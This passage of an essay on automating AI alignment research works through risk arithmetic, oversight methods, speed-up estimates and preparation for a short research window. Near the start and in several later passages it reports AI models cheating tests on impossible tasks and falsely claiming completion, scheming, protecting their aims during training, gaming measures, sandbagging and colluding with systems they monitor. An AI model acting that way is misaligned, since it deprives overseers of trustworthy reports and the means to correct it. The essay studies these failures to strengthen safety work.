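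Current models make errors that look like success. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of OpenAI's samples. These figures are evidence that models will present failed work as finished, but not that reviewers would miss it, because the testers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible.

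Other fields can tolerate undetected errors for a while because later experiments or failed products expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe way to learn from such errors. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy parts of the work well on the first attempt.

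### Ten studies with the same assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if each study in it is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies. A model that isn't scheming passes all of them, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, chance of passing all ten. Ten passes would then lower the developer's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 1 in 4,100.

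Now suppose that all ten studies assume a scheming model would reveal its aims in its chain of thought, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every study. The general formula is:

risk = 0.2p ÷ (0.2p + 0.8)

Here p is the chance that a scheming model passes every study. It is 0.5^n for n independent studies and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n with the shared assumption.

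| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the true risk is about 100 times what the developer would calculate by treating them as independent. Ninety more studies of the same kind barely reduce the true risk, but they bring the developer's mistaken estimate close to zero. A large volume of research can therefore make an assessment worse, and a developer who would have hesitated after two studies might deploy after a hundred.

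A single study that doesn't rely on the assumption would reduce the risk more than the other ninety. If a scheming model had a 50% chance of also passing that study, a pass would cut the risk from 2.5% to 1.2%. Testing the assumption would reduce the risk even more. If researchers could lower the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.3%.

The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who describe ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Copies of one model are especially likely to produce such papers, but human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share methods. Researchers can easily see that two papers use the same interpretability tool, but they may miss an assumption that everyone makes.

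Some dependencies don't appear when researchers compare papers two at a time. For example, if somebody tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training to protect its aims, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

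More research creates more of these connections to track. The problem would be worse if agents also designed the measures, because a flaw in a measure affects all the later work that uses it.

### Scalable oversight and generalisation

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train agents for tasks on which human approval is a poor guide, and consider neither ready. One, scalable oversight, uses AI to improve people's judgements. In debate, for example, two copies of an AI argue about whether a research result is sound until they reach one disputed step, and a person judges only that step. Other methods split a task into pieces, have people or AI systems check each piece, and combine the answers.

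Splitting a fuzzy task may produce more fuzzy tasks. Part of a safety assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is to the large model the developer wants to release. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking a team of ordinary online workers to evaluate a new string theory paper. Splitting up the work and having AIs debate the paper might not make up for the workers' lack of physics knowledge.

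Combining the pieces is also difficult. Debate works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, so that one false step refutes it. But the pieces of a safety assessment are probabilities, and they depend on each other in ways that existing methods don't model. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed networks that map how each piece of evidence depends on the rest, but these can include only the connections that somebody knows about.

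The alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For instance, a developer that wants agents to design experiments revealing whether a model is honest could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since each prediction is right or wrong. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agents will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the harder task, which it lacked to begin with. A detailed theory of how models generalise might remove the need for that check, but nobody has one yet.

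Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying both methods on problems where somebody knows the answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge questions that are easy for a specialist, who would then mark their verdicts. Agents could also attempt research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended. To give people less evidence to read, an agent could periodically run a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has found. A separate agent would test these studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone. Asking an agent to pick out the most important papers would also reduce the reading, but people would have to trust its choice.

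### Replies to the argument

Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of Bowkis and colleagues yet, but Chen and colleagues answered part of their argument in Anthropic's August study. They agree that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through. They chose to work on deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks because they could test fixes on public benchmarks instead of relying on human judgement.

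This is a good reason to start with those problems. Human judgement still matters, because people chose the benchmarks, and much can depend on that choice. The prompt-injection method, for example, did well on one test but worsened results on another. Chen and colleagues contrast their problems with harder ones, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal.

Other researchers had already questioned whether alignment has to succeed at the first attempt. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues that developers can learn from many failures, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

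If they are right, an overconfident assessment would usually lead to an incident that people could survive and study. But the argument depends on smooth progress, and the plan to automate alignment research matters most if progress becomes very fast. A developer that trains a much more capable model every few weeks would have little time to learn from each incident.

### Work that could fill a short window

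Problems with a reliable score can use many copies, but the copies would soon run out of them. The ten searches in the August study took at most 2,400 hours of the copies' work, which a thousand copies could do in about two and a half hours. Longer searches on the same benchmarks would probably add little, so a developer would need new benchmarks, and designing those is conceptual work. People could write many of them before the window opens.

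Direct work could absorb far more labour. The Allen Institute's model learnt from 5.5 trillion tokens of text. If a copy needed an hour to examine each million tokens for anything that might teach bad behaviour, the whole collection would take 5.5 million hours. Ten thousand copies could finish in 23 days, while a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 2,750 years. The benefit would depend on knowing what kind of text does harm, which the copies could investigate with experiments.

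Copies could also search for ways a proposed safeguard fails. For example, they might look for a model that scores as honest on a new measure of deception but still misleads people. A reviewer could check any example quickly, so thousands of copies could search at once without creating thousands of hours of review. This turns part of a conceptual question into one whose answers are easy to check. If the search finds nothing, people learn less, because all the copies may have overlooked the same kind of failure.

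Oversight research can use many copies when the experiments don't need human participants. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one group of agents hides errors in a set of research papers and another tries to find them. Each round would have a clear result. Experiments that measure how well AI help improves people's judgement would need human volunteers and specialists, so their pace would depend on recruitment. Weaker models could stand in for the people, as in Anthropic's April study, but researchers would then have to decide how far the results apply to humans.

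More copies would probably help least with choosing measures, deciding which lines of research to pursue, and making the final assessment. They could produce hundreds of proposals, but somebody would still have to choose among them without a reliable test. The table of risks suggests that at the end of six months a developer might gain more from ten copies working on a new kind of evidence than from a thousand producing more of a familiar kind. The developer would first have to recognise which evidence was new, which is also a fuzzy task.

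## A six-month window worked through

Suppose a developer wants 20 field-years of alignment research from a six-month window. Research would have to go 40 times as fast as it does in today's field. Duplicated work and a shortage of experiments both reduce what the copies can do. A short calculation can combine the two effects, but it is only illustrative because nobody has measured λ or ρ for alignment research.

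### From labour to field-years

Suppose the copies supply 10,000 times as much labour as the field's roughly 1,000 people. Over six months they would do 5 million researcher-years of work, slightly more than all the chips OpenAI used to run models in the autumn of 2025 could have supplied. This is a generous assumption for alignment research alone.

To allow for duplication, raise 10,000 to the power λ. Effective labour, L, is then 100 times today's if λ is 0.5, 1,000 times if it is 0.75, and 10,000 times if it is 1. Then put L into the CES formula with equal weights, a ρ of −0.2, and experiment compute, K, fixed at today's level of 1:

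speed-up = [0.5 × K^−0.2 + 0.5 × L^−0.2]^−5

If L is 100, L^−0.2 is 0.398. The average of that and 1 is 0.699, and 0.699 to the power of −5 is 6.0. Half a year at six times the usual speed produces 3.0 field-years.

| λ | Effective labour | L^−0.2 | Average with the compute term | Speed-up | Field-years in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.398 | 0.699 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.626 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
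| 1 | 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.579 | 15.3 | 7.7 |

All three results are far below 20 field-years. More copies would not close the gap, because with this ρ and today's experiment compute, even unlimited labour gives a speed-up of only 32, or 16 field-years in six months.

Adding chips for experiments helps much more than adding copies. If experiment compute quadruples (K = 4), the compute term falls from 1 to 0.758. With λ at 0.5, the average is 0.578, the speed-up is 15.5 and the window yields 7.8 field-years, about as much as running 10,000 times as many copies would. The window yields 15 field-years if λ is 0.75 and 25 if λ is 1. Reaching 20 field-years would take about 18 times today's experiment compute if λ is 0.5, 6 times if it is 0.75, and 3 times if it is 1.

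The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ. The entries are field-years in six months.

| ρ | Experiment compute | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | Today's | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| −0.4 | 4 times | 6.2 | 8.7 | 10 |
| −0.2 | Today's | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| −0.2 | 4 times | 7.8 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | Today's | 5.0 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | 4 times | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Only four of the 18 combinations reach 20 field-years, and three of those assume that the copies never duplicate each other's work. Duplication hardly matters if ρ is −0.4, because the shortage of experiments has already stopped extra labour from helping, but it makes a tenfold difference if ρ is 0.

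### What the formula leaves out

Later field-years are less valuable than earlier ones because ideas get harder to find, though the number of field-years doesn't change. If φ is −1 and the first year adds 5%, as before, eight field-years would enlarge the stock of ideas by 34%, and the next eight would add another 27 percentage points.

The formula treats an hour of a copy's work as equal to an hour of a human researcher's. If copies thought well enough that an hour of their work was worth ten human hours, effective labour with λ at 0.5 would rise from 100 to 1,000, and the window would yield 5.2 field-years instead of 3.0. But a copy's hour could be worth less than a person's on open questions like those the agents failed on in the Princeton-led study.

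Faster copies would lose less work to duplication. If 200 times as many researchers each supplied 50 times as much working time, and a λ of 0.5 applied only to their number, the result would be 4.9 field-years.

More efficient experiments would help in the same way as extra chips. If the copies could run twice as many useful experiments on the same hardware, the total would rise from 3.0 to 4.9. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that a company with automated research could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in about 15,000 chip-hours, or a week on 100 H100s. It could train about 45 such models with the compute needed for one pair of the large runs described earlier. These smaller models would help alignment research only if they misbehave in the same ways as the newest ones.

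Running the copies would occupy around 480,000 H100s, but the calculation leaves experiment compute unchanged. If the copies took half the chips that alignment experiments use today, the total would fall from 3.0 field-years to 1.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves to future research how a developer should divide chips between running copies and running experiments.

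The equal weights are also a guess. With λ at 0.5, the window yields 10 field-years if compute has a weight of 0.25, as it might for mostly theoretical work, and 1.1 if the weight is 0.75.

### Three problems

A developer could get eight field-years of research and still not have the result it needs, because the longest chain of experiments leading to that result has to fit into six months and somebody has to be able to check the answer.

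Sycophancy is a measurable failure. Suppose people take a week to write and inspect the tests, and five copies then search for a training method for two days. Applying the best method to a large model and evaluating it takes two more days, and auditing the result with new conversations takes three. One cycle lasts 14 days, so 12 fit in the window. A thousand copies could work on 200 failures at once if people could write 200 sets of tests.

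Another team can check the result by rerunning the tests. The August study by Chen and colleagues suggests that many copies could make good progress on such failures well within six months. The remaining doubts are whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the fix survives later training.

The interpretability program to detect lying, with its 5,000 agents, is less certain to finish in six months. It gets through about 18 feature dictionaries in that time, or 15 if a person takes two days to approve each one. That is enough if the program needs a dozen versions, but 30 would take 300 days even without the approvals.

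Agents can check many individual claims by experiment and test the finished detector on models that researchers have trained to lie. It is much harder to check whether the dictionary is the right tool. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ranks interpretability projects by difficulty. In its ranking, AI systems could soon try small variations on an existing method, such as changing one mathematical function inside it. They would find it harder to improve a method, and much harder to invent a new approach, partly because researchers still struggle to say how they would evaluate one. The lie-detection program could therefore succeed within the window if feature dictionaries are basically sound, but if they aren't, the agents may produce 18 increasingly refined versions of the wrong tool.

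Judging whether a model is safe is the hardest of the three. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people have to make this judgement for each new generation of agents. If a developer trains a new generation every six weeks, people have to make four such judgements in six months. A month-long test of a model's honesty leaves two weeks to fix any problems, and if the fix needs another month-long test, the developer can't keep to the schedule.

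Even with enough time, nobody could repeat the judgement to check whether it was right. The plan also requires that the first generation is not scheming, and people have to establish that before they can rely on the copies' work. More field-years would give people more evidence for later judgements, but they can't replace the first one.

### What other people expect

The calculated speed-ups of 6 to 15 are within the range of published guesses, most of which are about making AI more capable.

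Coding agents have probably already sped up research somewhat. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fitted several standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. With fixed compute, doubling labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

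*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* revises its author's earlier view that a tenfold speed-up in safety research would need dangerously capable models. The author came to believe that models still safe to use could provide it by running more rounds of experiments on their own. Even after lowering the estimate for their own project, they still considered the earlier view too pessimistic. They also expected most safety research to speed up more than their own, because it is less conceptual.

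| Source | Research covered | Speed-up | Years of ordinary progress in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, before the update | One interpretability project, with more capable but still safe models | 10 or more | 5 or more |
| The same post, after the update | The same project, with better tools only | 1.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Forethought's five researchers | AI progress with 900 times the labour | 1.5 to 20 | 0.75 to 10 |
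| Greenblatt and Lifland | Algorithms for more capable AI, after full automation | About 20 | About 10 |
| The calculation above, with ρ at −0.2 and today's experiment compute | Alignment research | 6 to 15 | 3 to 8 |

Most of the people Forethought interviewed said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

Forecasters have been more cautious. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave an 18% chance that AI progress would compress six years of advances into two, a threefold speed-up, even in scenarios where AI systems beat human researchers on month-long projects.

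In an online debate, one safety researcher made a more optimistic estimate, assuming that AIs do 3 million researcher-years of work a year, with a fifth going to alignment, and that each copy works at 50 times human speed. In six months, alignment would get the equivalent of about 10,000 top experts working for 25 years.

Those 250,000 researcher-years are 500 times the labour today's field supplies in six months. If λ is 0.5 for the number of researchers and ρ is −0.2, they yield 3.4 field-years. If the work needs no experiments, they yield 79 field-years. The researcher acknowledged that each copy would have little compute, but thought the copies could spend a very long time on theory. The estimate also assumes that the copies try hard even on tasks that people can't easily check, which is one of the hardest parts of the plan to establish.

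Others doubt that safety research will speed up as much as capability research. Chan and colleagues note that safety progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. One forecaster scored ten areas of AI research on how easily AI could speed them up, and concluded that most kinds of capability research would get a tenfold speed-up before most kinds of safety research. The main reason was that capability researchers get clearer feedback. The forecaster produced the scores by averaging rough personal judgements with ratings from language models.

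A critic of that forecast replied that feedback on capabilities will slow down, because once models can do week-long tasks, researchers will need week-long tests to see whether a new model is better, while many safety experiments can stay short. If that is right, part of the gap could close just as automated research becomes powerful, though some safety experiments, such as the month-long honesty test, can't be short.

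The most direct sceptical argument, from Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), is that alignment research is held back mainly by the difficulty of turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter. He thinks AI can suggest such questions, but can't yet replace the people who decide whether a question captures the original worry. If that work takes a tenth of researchers' time today and AI can't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the field to a tenfold speed-up, or five field-years in six months. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace people in this work within 18 months, so his forecast doesn't cover a window that opens much after September 2027.

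### What to prepare before the window opens

Developers and researchers can change several numbers in the calculation before the window opens. The next table starts from the case with λ at 0.5, ρ at −0.2 and today's experiment compute. It assumes that well-scoped problems would raise λ to 0.75, which is a guess, and that missing tools would take 45 days to build.

| Preparation | Field-years in six months |
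|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Scoped problems | 5.2 |
| Four times the experiment compute | 7.8 |
| Both | 15 |
| Both, but with the first 45 days lost to building tools | 11 |

Reserving compute makes the largest single difference. A developer can do this by promising a share of its chips before the window opens, when the promise is easier to make and nobody yet knows which research will need them. Gan finds that a developer loses little by committing to a fixed share this early instead of waiting to learn how productive safety research is, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. When Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025, no AI company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety during the window. The Apollo researcher adds that any safety method that depends on large-scale training needs support within the company beforehand, because everyone will want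 the chips at once.

Copies are less likely to duplicate each other's work when their problems are scoped, meaning that each one specifies the question, the data and what would count as an answer. The Apollo researcher suggests that in fields where AI will help most, people should spend a good part of their time writing such proposals instead of carrying them out. This approach suits research that divides easily among copies better than research where each step depends on the last. In the August study, starting from human ideas did not improve the copies' scores, which supports having people scope problems more than supply solutions.

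Tooling saves time at the start. The Apollo researcher wants pipelines that a developer can plug a new model into on the day it is ready. For example, a developer might want to use the new model to monitor other AI systems. Before the model arrives, people would set up the monitoring work and prepare tests of whether the model would cooperate with the systems it watches and whether it deliberately underperforms in evaluations. If the model passed, it could start monitoring at once.

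The researcher also suggests a way to identify pipelines that deserve large amounts of compute. A small organisation would get about $2.5 million to automate one safety method, and would spend the last $400,000 on a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improved predictably with spending, a funder could pay for much larger runs. This evidence would help in a six-month window, when a developer may have to decide within days how to allocate a billion dollars' worth of compute.

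How much of the research people can use depends on which measures they trust. If the copies produce 15 field-years of work but people have reliable measures for only a fifth of the problems, they can rely on three field-years, no more than the calculation gives with no preparation. The Apollo researcher expects that people will have to choose among thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand any of them, while some of the AI systems may be trying to game the measures. A reader of the essay proposed treating a measure like published software, with numbered versions and a public record of every change. Developers could also keep part of each test private and pay people who find ways to raise the score without making a model safer.

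Reviewers would then have to keep up with the extra output. The 200 reviewers in the earlier example could check a little over four field-years in six months if each result were worth a month of a researcher's work. Checking all 15 field-years would take about 700 people, most of today's technical field. If each result were worth only a week, it would take about 3,000. Reviewers also need experience with the kinds of mistakes AI researchers make, and they can get it by checking the work of weaker models now. A developer that waits until the window opens to hire and train reviewers will lose much of the six months.

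Some of this preparation will be wasted. The Apollo researcher expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to replace almost all the tools people build beforehand. The aim of preparing is to gain a head start of at least a few months, a large part of a six-month window, so that each model can immediately help make the next one safer.

Preparation is hardest for problems like judging whether a model is safe, because people can't yet write down what a good answer would look like. Unfinished theoretical work may still help. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can direct AI systems better in research they already partly understand. Work that people alone would need decades to make useful could therefore be worth starting now, especially in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have aims and make choices. A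 thousand fast copies could then begin with a partial theory and a list of where it fails.
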